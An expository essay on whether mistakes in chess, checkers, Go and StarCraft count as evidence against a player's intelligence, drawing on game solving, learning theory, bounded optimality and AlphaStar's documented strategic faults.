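# Does suboptimal play in very complex games show a lack of intelligence?

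## Optimal play, mistakes and solved games

Play is suboptimal when it achieves a worse result than the best choice of moves would have. Every known player, human or program, plays suboptimally in chess, Go and StarCraft (a real-time strategy computer game in which each player commands an army and sees only part of the map). Some people think mistakes in such games are no evidence against a player's intelligence, because the games are too large for anyone to avoid mistakes. Others think some mistakes are evidence against it, because they show that the player does not understand the game.

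Marion Tinsley was the leading checkers player for many years. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) calls him the greatest who ever lived and counts only three losses in his games from 1950 to 1991. It adds that he occasionally overlooked something and lost as a result. Given his four decades of results, it looks absurd to conclude from one such oversight that he was not intelligent. The same inference may look less absurd when a program that has beaten champions throws away a won position. Judging the inference in either case requires knowing what a mistake is and how to establish that a given move was one.

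### Minimax value and blunders

Here, a player is a human or program that chooses actions in a game or task. A player's policy is the rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every situation, including those that never come up in an actual game.

In chess, checkers, Othello and Go two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and what one side wins the other loses. Every position in such a game has a minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. For chess, as Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, point out, only three values are possible: White wins with best play, Black wins with best play, or the game is a draw. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a paper on computing perfect play, gives the value V of a position p by a recursion:

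- V(p) = the result of the game, if the game has ended at p;
- V(p) = the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m, otherwise.

Here p·m is the position reached from p by the move m. V is the value of a position for the player whose turn it is, and the minus sign is needed because the turn passes to the opponent after each move. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A small game is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose White has three moves, Left, Middle and Right, Black then has two replies, A and B, and the game ends there.

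| White's move | If Black replies A | If Black replies B | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | White wins | Black wins | −1 |
| Middle | Draw | White wins | 0 |
| Right | Draw | Draw | 0 |

The calculation works backward from the end of the game. After Left, Black loses with A and wins with B. A perfect Black plays B, so the position is worth +1 to Black and −1 to White. After Middle, Black draws with A and loses with B, so Black plays A. After Right, the only possible result is a draw. White picks the largest of −1, 0 and 0, so the starting position is worth 0.

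A blunder is a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it. Left is a blunder because White could have forced a draw, but Black can now force a win. Play is optimal if it never worsens the minimax value, as is true of both Middle and Right. A player in a lost position therefore cannot blunder, because the value cannot get worse. The definition also implies that every position has at least one move that is not a blunder.

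The result of a game doesn't reliably show whether a player blundered. If White plays Left and Black answers with A, White wins despite blundering, because Black blunders too. The definition also leaves out the chance that an opponent will go wrong, which practical players care about. Middle gives Black a chance to go wrong and Right gives none, yet the two moves have the same value. Anderson and colleagues mention a softer notion, under which Right would be a kind of blunder if real opponents often went wrong after Middle, but they use the strict definition, as this report does.

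StarCraft does not fit the scheme, because its players act at the same time and cannot see everything. In games with hidden information or chance, optimal play means getting the highest possible expected reward, which is the best average result a player could achieve with the information available. Someone who takes a bet at very good odds and loses has not made a mistake in this sense.

### How to solve a game

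To solve a game is to prove its minimax value. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- *Ultra-weakly solved*: the value of the starting position is known, but no strategy that achieves it. Hex on large boards is an example. The first player wins with perfect play, and nobody knows how.
- *Weakly solved*: the value is known together with a strategy that secures it from the start of the game.
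- *Strongly solved*: the value is known for every position that can arise.

Labeling arbitrary moves as blunders requires a strong solution, at least for the part of the game in which the moves occur. A weak solution of checkers gives a way to avoid losing from the starting position, but it may not contain the winning reply to a losing mistake, because proving the draw doesn't require it.

A tablebase is a computed table that gives the perfect-play result of every chess position with few pieces. In checkers, such a table is called an endgame database. Programmers build these tables by working backwards, a method called retrograde analysis. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes the method using two growing sets of positions: W, in which the player to move wins, and L, in which the player to move loses.

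1. The rules of the game supply the first members. In chess, a position in which the player to move stands in checkmate goes into L.
2. A position joins W if at least one move from it leads to a position in L, because the opponent then has to move in a lost position.
3. A position joins L if every move from it leads to a position in W.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3. Each round adds the positions in which the win takes one ply more than before, a ply being one move by one player.
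5. When a round adds nothing new, the positions in neither set are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so it helps to finish the databases for fewer pieces first. Schaeffer and colleagues started with all one-piece checkers positions and worked up to ten pieces, one piece at a time. Their databases cover 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, but in 2001 newer computers did the same work in a month.

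The values in an endgame table are exact because none are estimated, but they can be very strange. One checkers position with ten pieces is a forced win that takes 279 plies, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that correct endgame play sometimes looks artificial and counterintuitive. A table may therefore mark a move as a blunder even when nobody could expect a human to avoid it.

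Backward construction alone does not reach the opening position of checkers, which has 24 pieces, so Schaeffer's group also searched forwards from the start until each line reached a position in the databases. Such a search can skip most of the game. In the small example above, once White knows that Middle secures a draw and that reply B refutes Left, there is no need to examine reply A. Alpha-beta search, the standard method of game programs, is based on this saving. With b moves in each position and a depth of d plies, a full search visits about b^d positions and alpha-beta search, at best, about b^(d/2). The stored proof for checkers has about 10⁷ positions, each of which represents a further search of about 10⁷ positions. The total is about 10¹⁴, or roughly one in every five million positions in the game.

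### The state of checkers, Othello, chess and Go

The size for checkers in the table below comes from Schaeffer's group. The sizes for Othello, chess and Go come from *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) and *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016).

| Game | Positions | How far solved |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly solved (2007): a draw |
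| Othello | about 10²⁸ | Weakly solved (announced 2023): a draw |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | Only positions with up to seven pieces |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Only much smaller boards |

Takizawa split the Othello proof at the point where 36 of the 64 squares are still empty. He selected a set of these positions whose values would together determine the value of the starting position, and predicted each one. He then calculated the true values on a supercomputer with a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program. When a prediction was wrong, he replaced it with the true value and selected again, until no selected position was left unsolved.

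The figure for chess is an estimate. Tromp and his helpers constructed a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements that contains every legal position, drew two million at random, and checked whether each could arise in a real game. About one in eighteen could, and the resulting total has a statistical error below one per cent. Chess thus has about 10²⁴ times as many positions as checkers. A game starts with 32 pieces, but the complete tablebases only cover positions with up to seven. In 2016, Anderson and colleagues put the size of the seven-piece tables at more than a hundred terabytes, though later formats are far more compact. Work on eight-piece tables is unfinished.

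The number of possible positions in Go is known exactly, but counting them took over 250,000 hours of processor time, without evaluating any. Researchers have solved Go only on much smaller boards. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009) gives values for boards of up to 30 intersections, with only a lower bound for the 3 × 10 board; the full board has 361. On 5 × 5, the first player, Black, takes the entire board with optimal play. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) confirms this result under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position, with searches of at most 89 seconds for each of White's possible replies to an opening move in the centre. However, the effort grows steeply with board size. Van der Werf and Winands needed 603 million search steps for 5 × 5 and 363 billion for 4 × 7, which has three more intersections. According to course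 notes from the University of Alberta, the search is infeasible from 8 × 8 upwards.

Takizawa notes that programs for chess and Go play above human level without solving either game. In an unsolved game, even a loss may not show that the loser made a mistake. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so anyone who loses from the normal starting position must have made a mistake. In chess, nobody has ruled out that White can force a win from the first move. If White can, Black may lose without making any mistakes.

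### Why an engine's evaluation is not proof

Most talk of mistakes in chess concerns positions with far more than seven pieces. For these, commentators rely on engines, programs that find strong moves in any position. An engine searches a limited number of plies ahead, then scores the positions it reaches with a heuristic, a rule that usually gives a good estimate. The checkers project kept such estimates separate from proven results. Its solving programs gave each position a proven value, a partly proven one such as "at least a draw", or a heuristic assessment. They used the heuristic assessments only to decide where to search next.

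Anderson and colleagues explain that they did not use engines to find human errors because an engine may rate one move above another even when both lead to the same result with best play. It is then hard to call the lower-rated move an error. For example, an engine might give one move an advantage of 0.6 pawns and another 0.2 when both resulting positions are draws, so the moves have the same minimax value. There is no clear rule for deciding which differences in rating count as errors, and a list of errors made this way would mix the player's mistakes with peculiarities of the engine.

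An engine can sometimes prove that a position is won, for example by finding a checkmate against every defence. Otherwise, a large drop in its evaluation that persists as the search goes deeper is good evidence of a blunder, since the best engines are much stronger than any human, though an even deeper search could change that conclusion. Careful human analysis can need correcting too. Van der Werf and Winands found several errors in the solutions of small Go boards that human experts had published.

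### Elo ratings and intelligence

Players can compare their strength without knowing any minimax values, because results against one another are enough. The usual measure is the Elo rating, a number estimated from game results that predicts a player's expected score against rated opponents. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the expected score per game is

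E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player has an expected score of 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. According to Anderson and colleagues, most amateur chess players have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and usually fewer than five people are rated above 2800 at any time. As they concede, a single number cannot capture all of a player's strengths and weaknesses, but it predicts results well. A rating compares a player with other players and does not measure how far they are from perfect play.

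Intelligence is harder to define. One workable definition is the ability to reach goals across varied situations, though researchers dispute it and many prefer others. A blunder is a failure in only one situation. A database that covers the position can prove that Tinsley's move turned a draw into a loss, but to conclude that he was unintelligent, one must also assume that failure in that position is connected with failure in a wide range of other situations.

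## The argument that every learned player is biased and suboptimal

Some people reject that assumption for very complex games, arguing that every learned player has biases and plays some positions badly. A learned player's way of choosing moves comes from finite experience rather than from a proof or a complete table. Human players and programs that train on millions of games both fit this definition.

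The version below is a reconstruction. Several researchers defend parts of it, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with judging intelligence.

1. The game has far more situations than the player can store or examine.
2. The player has met only a tiny share of them.
3. The player must therefore choose moves in new situations by generalising from familiar ones.
4. Many different generalisations fit the player's experience equally well, so the player needs an inductive bias: assumptions by which it prefers some of them over others.
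5. In a game this large, no such assumptions lead to the best move everywhere.
6. So every learned player is biased and plays some situations suboptimally.
7. So a mistake is no evidence that a player lacks intelligence.

The claims about size and experience are easy to check for chess. Someone who plays ten games a day for sixty years, of 80 positions each, encounters fewer than 18 million positions. A program that plays a billion games of 100 positions each encounters at most 10¹¹ positions. Since chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, the program encounters no more than about one in 5 × 10³³ of them. It is much harder to establish that error is unavoidable, or that unavoidable error makes mistakes uninformative.

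### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton work on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises their big world hypothesis: in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the hypothesis in the same terms. If it is true of a game, more experience will never make the player perfect, because the player cannot represent the perfect policy. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers conclude that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

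Javed and Sutton propose this as a hypothesis about many problems, and not everyone expects it to hold. Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which deep neural networks will keep converging towards one shared statistical model of reality.

Work on embedded agents, which are part of the environment they act in, comes closer to a proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses an imaginary agent, Emmy, who has to be smaller than the world that contains her and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent such an agent as an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, inside an unbounded environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite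 grid of black and white cells, each of which changes according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. They prove that an embedded automaton always has finite capacity, so there are patterns of response that it cannot produce.

They also prove that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, but only for a goal they call interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex and its past behaviour helps to predict it. That result doesn't directly concern winning games. The proof of finite capacity doesn't show that an automaton must play chess suboptimally either, because perfect chess may not be among the responses it cannot produce. A chess player is also not embedded in the chessboard. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Emmy, who is part of her universe, with Alexei, who can act on his and watch what happens, and a chess player is more like Alexei. The rules of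 chess fill only a few pages, so a player can know them completely.

The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* (2025) implies that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. An agent's performance on long tasks can therefore be guaranteed only where it is feasible to learn such a model and use it to plan far ahead. In chess the model is easy to learn, because it consists of the rules, so the difficulty lies in planning far ahead.

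### Leung's theorem on small and big worlds

In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) defines what it means for a world to be too big for someone. A decision maker has to find out which of N possible states of the world is the true one. The true state never changes, and in each period the decision maker guesses it, then receives a noisy signal that is more likely in some states than in others. Someone with unlimited memory would learn the truth in the long run, but Leung's decision maker has only M memory states and can record information only by moving between them. N measures the complexity of the problem, and M measures the ability of the decision maker. The world is small if N/M is small, and big otherwise.

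Suppose there are two possible states of the world, equally likely at the start, and each signal is twice as likely to point to the true one as to the false one. With two memory states, the decision maker does best by following the latest signal, and is right two-thirds of the time. With a third memory state, the decision maker can keep a well-supported guess after a single contrary signal, and can be right arbitrarily close to four-fifths of the time.

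Now suppose there are three equally likely states and three memory states, and each signal is twice as likely in the state it points to as in either of the others. If the decision maker uses one memory state for each possible answer, the guesses are right half the time. If the decision maker instead ignores one state and uses all the memory to tell the other two apart, the guesses are right about four-fifths of the time in those two states and never in the ignored one, which averages about 53 per cent. Ignoring a real possibility completely is therefore better here than giving every possibility equal attention. By Leung's formulas, this is true whenever each signal is less than three times as likely in the state it points to as in either of the others, and ignoring a state is worse when signals are clearer than that.

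For any fixed problem, the lowest achievable loss shrinks exponentially as M/N grows. Leung's limit theorem describes what happens when M grows and N grows in proportion to Mʰ. Here the loss is the long-run share of wrong guesses.

- If h < 1, memory grows faster than complexity, and the lowest achievable loss tends to 0.
- If h ≥ 1, memory grows no faster than complexity. If, in addition, no vanishingly small fraction of the states carries a substantial share of the prior probability, the loss tends to 1, so the decision maker learns almost nothing.

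The theorem also requires that no signal becomes overwhelmingly informative and that nearly all the likely states remain distinguishable. If some small group of states carries a substantial share of the probability, the decision maker can concentrate on that group, which keeps the loss below 1.

Leung's model supports the argument in one important way. In a big world, the best use of a limited memory can include systematic errors, which are mistakes that recur whenever a certain kind of situation arises. However, we can't apply the theorem to chess simply by setting N to 10⁴⁴. Leung assumes that every state has its own best answer, so the number of answers to remember grows with the number of states. A chess player usually chooses among a few dozen legal moves, and vast numbers of positions call for the same kind of move for the same reason, so those positions can share memory.

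### Why a large game can have a short rule

The number of positions in a game is therefore a poor guide to how hard the game is to play perfectly. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have arbitrarily many positions, but the rule for perfect play fits in a few sentences.

For chess, a counting argument seems to show that no network could store perfect play. A complete table would assign one of three values to each of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions, so there are 3 to the power of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ possible tables. A neural network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can represent at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ different tables, a tiny fraction of the total.

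But the true table for chess follows from the rules by the minimax recursion, and a short program that applies the recursion would eventually calculate the value of any position. In this sense, perfect chess fits into a very small memory, but there isn't enough time to run the program. The capacity that matters for chess is mostly how much a player can calculate before it has to move.

Complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, offers better support for pessimism. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983, under a common version of the rule against repetition. So no method can be both perfect and fast on boards of every size. But these proofs concern how time grows with board size in the hardest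 positions, so they do not rule out a fast and perfect method for the ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard or the 19 × 19 Go board.

A player also doesn't need to handle every position correctly to avoid mistakes in its actual games. The proof that checkers is a draw needed only about one position in five million. A learned player could in principle hold the draw in every game even if its policy had many errors in positions that its own moves never allow. The size of chess and Go therefore doesn't prove that every learned player of them makes mistakes, though this is very plausible and the record of actual play supports it.

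### Three meanings of "biased"

The conclusion that every learned player is biased sounds like a criticism, but "biased" has several meanings.

- *Inductive bias* consists of the assumptions that a learner needs in order to generalise.
- *Statistical bias* is the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. If v is the true value and v̂ the estimate, the bias is E[v̂] − v, where E stands for the average over many repetitions.
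- *Cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning. Overconfidence is an example.

A Go player who assumes that a position and its mirror image have the same value has an inductive bias. The assumption is true, speeds up learning and causes no mistakes. A player who estimates the value of risky attacks only from games against beginners will, on average, overrate those attacks. This is a statistical bias. A player who keeps expecting these attacks to work after many defeats by stronger opponents has a cognitive bias.

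Every learned player has to generalise, so it has an inductive bias, which can cause mistakes but does not have to. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than any other on average over all possible problems. *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies* (2023) describes the usual reply, which is that real data tend to favour simpler models, so the average over all possible problems is not the relevant one. Chess and Go are two particular problems with short rules, and a learner whose assumptions suit them can do far better at them than other learners. The same paper also describes how a preference for simplicity can trap a learning system in a solution that appears to be the best overall but isn't.

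Mistakes do not prove statistical bias either. Suppose one move wins 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and a player tries each in ten practice games. The two observed win rates are unbiased estimates, but the worse move will still have more wins about a quarter of the time by chance.

The argument starts from the fact that learners need assumptions, which makes them "biased" only in a harmless sense. If its conclusion suggests that all learners reason badly or err in a consistent direction, it uses "biased" in a different sense. Leung's results show that even an apparent cognitive bias may not be bad reasoning. Someone who never considers that their own ability might be low looks overconfident, but ignoring that possibility may be the best use of a limited memory in a big world.

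### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Learning theorists often split a learner's shortfall into three parts. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π. Write π* for the best possible policy, π₁ for the best policy that the player can represent, π₂ for the representable policy that best fits the player's experience, and π₃ for the policy that the player ends up with. Then

J(π*) − J(π₃) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] + [J(π₂) − J(π₃)].

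The brackets contain, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The following figures are invented, and the reward is the expected score against a fixed group of opponents.

| Policy | Expected score | Loss compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.90 | |
| Best the player can represent | 0.80 | 0.10 (approximation error) |
| Best fit to the player's experience | 0.74 | 0.06 (estimation error) |
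| Policy the player ends up with | 0.70 | 0.04 (optimisation error) |

The big world hypothesis concerns approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. The point about finite experience concerns estimation error, which would remain even if the player could represent every policy. Neither covers optimisation error, which arises when training stops too early or gets stuck. This error can be negative, because a policy that fits past experience less closely sometimes does better in new situations.

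Training on more games reduces the estimation error, and better training methods reduce the optimisation error. A larger network can reduce the approximation error, but it may need more games to avoid a larger estimation error. The total error can be large or tiny, and the argument that every learned player falls short of perfect play applies equally to one that falls short by 0.20 and one that falls short by 0.001.

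### Satisficing and bounded optimality

If nobody can play perfectly, one might judge players by a more realistic standard. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, suggested in 1955 that people choose the first option that reaches a satisfactory level, which he called the aspiration level, instead of searching through every option for the best one (Das, 2006, *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*). This is known as satisficing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, list the usual reasons for it: limited cognitive ability, too little time and incomplete knowledge.

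Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, six of which are good enough by the player's standard. A player who satisfices, looking at moves in random order and stopping at the first good enough one, will examine four or five moves on average. The player avoids examining most of the moves, but the chosen move may not be the best of the six. Das describes a simulated contest in which a satisficing method still equalled or beat more sophisticated statistical ones. But Das objects that satisficing does not specify what counts as satisfactory, or how to tell whether one shortcut is better than another.

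Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, compared several stricter standards in 1997. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A calculatively rational agent would find that action if it had enough time. The short minimax program for chess is calculatively rational but useless, since it would run out of time before making its first move.

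Russell also considered agents that weigh whether more thinking is worth the time, as chess players do when they decide whether to spend another ten minutes on a position. But that decision also takes thought. Das points out that one would then have to consider how long to think about how long to think, and so on without end.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress, because it is a standard for whole programs and not for single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Das credits the first definition to Eric Horvitz in 1987. Russell's formula is

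l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), taken over all programs l in L_M.

M now stands for the machine, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs the program l. E is the environment, U is the utility function, and V is the expected utility of that behaviour in E.

A bounded-optimal player can still make mistakes, including systematic ones. Suppose a machine can run only three programs, and each position it faces is either a common type or a rare one. The last two columns show the overall share of right moves when 10 per cent of positions are rare and when 50 per cent are.

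| Program | Right moves in common positions | Right moves in rare positions | Overall, 10% rare | Overall, 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If all correct moves are equally valuable and 10 per cent of positions are rare, A is the bounded-optimal program, even though it gets every rare position wrong. If opponents discover this weakness and steer play so that half the positions are rare, C becomes the bounded-optimal program. Which program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the environment as well as the machine.

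Das observes that an agent with many tasks has to divide its resources among them, so the program that is best across all of them may not be best at any one. So people could still blunder at chess even if the human brain were bounded-optimal for the conditions in which it evolved.

How a result looks depends heavily on the players' resources. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match in 1997 to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. According to Edge's *Humans*, Kasparov used about as much power as a light bulb and evaluated perhaps three moves a second, while Deep Blue used far more power and evaluated vastly more moves. His defeat therefore does not show that he used his resources less well than Deep Blue did.

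By this standard, a mistake is excusable if no program on the same machine could avoid it without doing worse overall. Many mistakes are not excusable. New versions of chess engines often beat old versions on the same computer, so the old versions were not the best programs for that computer. Similarly, people who improve after a year of chess lessons still have much the same brain. Das thinks it is extremely hard to design a bounded-optimal agent for any reasonably complex problem, and possibly hard to prove that an agent is one. A player's limits therefore explain why it makes some mistakes, but rarely show that it had to make a particular one.

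### How much evidence a mistake provides

If all learned players make mistakes in chess, then imperfect play alone does not show a lack of intelligence. But some mistakes may still be evidence of it, because players can differ in how often they make mistakes and in which positions.

Probability theory makes the difference clear. The likelihood ratio of a mistake is

P(mistake | weak player) / P(mistake | strong player),

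where P(mistake | weak player) is the probability that a weak player makes a mistake in the position. By Bayes' theorem, one multiplies the earlier odds that the player is weak by this ratio to get the new odds. The error rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that weak and strong were equally likely before the mistake.

| Position | Weak players err | Strong players err | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the player is weak |
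|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Easy | 5% | 0.1% | 50 to 1 | 98% |

Both groups make mistakes in both kinds of position, as the argument predicts, but a mistake is weak evidence in a hard position and strong evidence in an easy one. Everyone making mistakes only means that neither probability is zero. For a mistake never to be evidence, the ratio would have to be exactly 1 in every position. It probably is close to 1 in positions like the checkers win that takes 279 plies, because both weak and strong human players would almost certainly miss the win.

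In the easy positions, weak players find a right move 95 per cent of the time and strong players 99.9 per cent, so each right move is also slight evidence that the player is strong. If the moves are independent, 78 right moves are enough to outweigh one mistake, so an occasional oversight hardly counts against Tinsley as a checkers player, given everything else he played. But systematic errors are not independent. Once a player is known to go wrong in a certain kind of position, another mistake of the same kind adds little evidence of weakness.

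These ratios concern skill at the game, and mistakes are weaker evidence about intelligence. Suppose 60 per cent of more intelligent players are strong and 40 per cent are weak, the proportions are reversed among less intelligent players, and intelligence affects mistakes only through skill. More intelligent players would then err in 2.06 per cent of easy positions and less intelligent players in 3.04 per cent. A mistake that favours weak play by 50 to 1 would therefore favour lower intelligence by only about 1.5 to 1.

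## The view that some mistakes reveal missing understanding

Some people accept that nobody plays complex games perfectly but still count a mistake as evidence against a player's intelligence if a weaker player would see and correct it at once. The size of the game doesn't excuse such a mistake, because the weaker player faces the same game, often with less experience, and avoids it. As with other mistakes in easy positions, a player who lacks understanding is more likely to make it than one who has it.

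These people explain such mistakes by saying that the player has learned what to do without learning why. Someone who locks the front door every night to keep burglars out won't bother if the back wall has collapsed, but someone who locks it only out of habit still will. An observer can't tell the two apart while the wall is standing. In a game, a player understands an action if it grasps what the action achieves well enough to drop or adapt it when it stops working. A player could therefore win thousands of games without this understanding, and the lack of it would show only in an unusual situation.

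The main example here is AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019.

### How AlphaStar learned to play

In StarCraft II, each player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings and an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Trial and error alone fails in such a game. For example, a program that can already fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft effective.

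AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. The team trained a neural network to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 per cent, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting network already ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

The team then improved the program by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A penalty kept its policy close to the human-like one, and in some games the program also earned rewards for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with all of these aids reached an internal Elo rating of 1,540, while agents trained without human data reached 149, on a scale where a program that never acts has 0.

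A program that practises only against itself can go round in circles. It may learn strategy A, then B, which beats A, then C, which beats B but loses to A. To prevent this, the team trained twelve agents together in what they called a league:

- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every other player in the league.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
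- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

The league kept saved copies of all these agents as opponents, and after 44 days it contained almost 900 players. In half of its games, a main agent played a saved opponent chosen with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of these games respectively.

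DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and entered it anonymously on the game's official server. The final Protoss, Terran and Zerg agents earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which placed them above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, was rated about 6,336. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these tests did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

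### The faults in AlphaStar's games

Within days of the paper's publication, a writer using the name orthonormal criticised AlphaStar's strategy in a LessWrong forum post titled *AlphaStar*. The writer praised the program's control of its units but described its strategies as a few solid plans that it seldom adapted to the opponent. In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own units by surrounding them with factories. Terran factories can lift off and move aside, but AlphaStar destroyed one, then began rebuilding it before the units had left.

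A commenter under the post described a similar failure. Terran players often block the entrance to their base with supply depots, which they can lower to let their own units through and raise to keep enemies out. AlphaStar had learned to build depots near the entrance and to raise them during an attack. In one game, however, it left a gap in the wall and raised the depots after the enemy had already run through, so raising them did nothing to keep the enemy out.

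The post also criticises AlphaStar's scouting, which means finding out what the opponent is building in time to prepare for it. One commenter claimed that AlphaStar never scouted buildings, but withdrew the claim after two members of the AlphaStar team showed examples of it doing so on a StarCraft programme. AlphaStar looked for particular buildings early in the game, though it scouted less well than it did other things.

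In exhibition games soon afterwards, AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. In the game it lost, it played Terran and built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral's late-game army destroyed them, but AlphaStar kept building the same units until the game ended. Another player at the same event won seven of his ten games against AlphaStar, and a commenter thought he had largely worked out how the program played by the end.

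In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) examined 90 of AlphaStar's recorded games and found more such mistakes. In one game, AlphaStar's army was repeatedly driven back for several minutes by Lurkers, Zerg units that stay invisible unless a detector unit reveals them. AlphaStar had everything it needed to build a detector but never built one. In another game, it lost to a variant of the cannon rush, in which the attacker secretly puts up buildings near the enemy base and advances with gun towers. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual version, but this opponent placed one tower in a narrow space between two other buildings, and AlphaStar's workers split up and failed to destroy it.

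These cases fit the idea that AlphaStar had learned actions without learning what they were for. However, critics picked out these striking examples, and nobody has reported how often such mistakes happened. A commenter traced the game with the trapped units to a version of AlphaStar that, according to Vinyals and colleagues, had trained for 27 of the 44 days. Further training may have removed that fault, though the loss to Serral came later.

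One commenter suggested that AlphaStar could beat strong players despite some foolish mistakes because it produced the right units at the right times, without any lapses of memory or attention. A player with very good execution can therefore earn a high rating despite poor strategy.

### Whether AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning

Orthonormal attributes these faults to a lack of causal reasoning, meaning thoughts such as "if I did X, the opponent could do Y, so I should do X′ instead". A person can work this out before ever meeting Y. In the league, agents that played X gave way to agents that played X′ only after some agent had developed Y and won with it. This process may eventually lead to the same policy, but each step of move and countermove takes a great many games.

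If so, AlphaStar should have had no good answer to strategies that no agent in the league had developed. It should also have been bad at placing buildings, because the position of a single building matters little, even though the whole layout can decide a battle. Playing Zerg at a high level depends heavily on reacting to the opponent, but AlphaStar's Zerg agents had apparently settled on early attacks. The post therefore predicts that the Terran and Protoss agents would have had no practice against a good Zerg player in the late game. This account fits the ratings, in which the Zerg agent was the weakest of the three, and the Terran agent's loss to Serral, who won with a late-game Zerg army.

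But a person who had never met such an army might also start with the wrong units, so that mistake could come from a lack of practice rather than a lack of causal reasoning. AlphaStar also kept building those units while they were visibly failing, which is better evidence for orthonormal's explanation, because a person would probably have asked what was going wrong.

There is also evidence that AlphaStar could cope with strategies it had not trained against. Vinyals and colleagues kept a set of agents out of the league and trained them to follow 17 chosen strategies, including a cannon rush and an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against them as training went on. Still, all these agents had started from the same human examples, so their strategies were probably less surprising than the ones people later found to beat AlphaStar.

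Several commenters disputed that these faults show a kind of reasoning is missing. One argued that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which training could eventually find through many small improvements to a network. He pointed to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose neural network can play at a professional level without looking ahead, even in parts of the game that never came up in training. This is hard to explain as a list of memorised responses.

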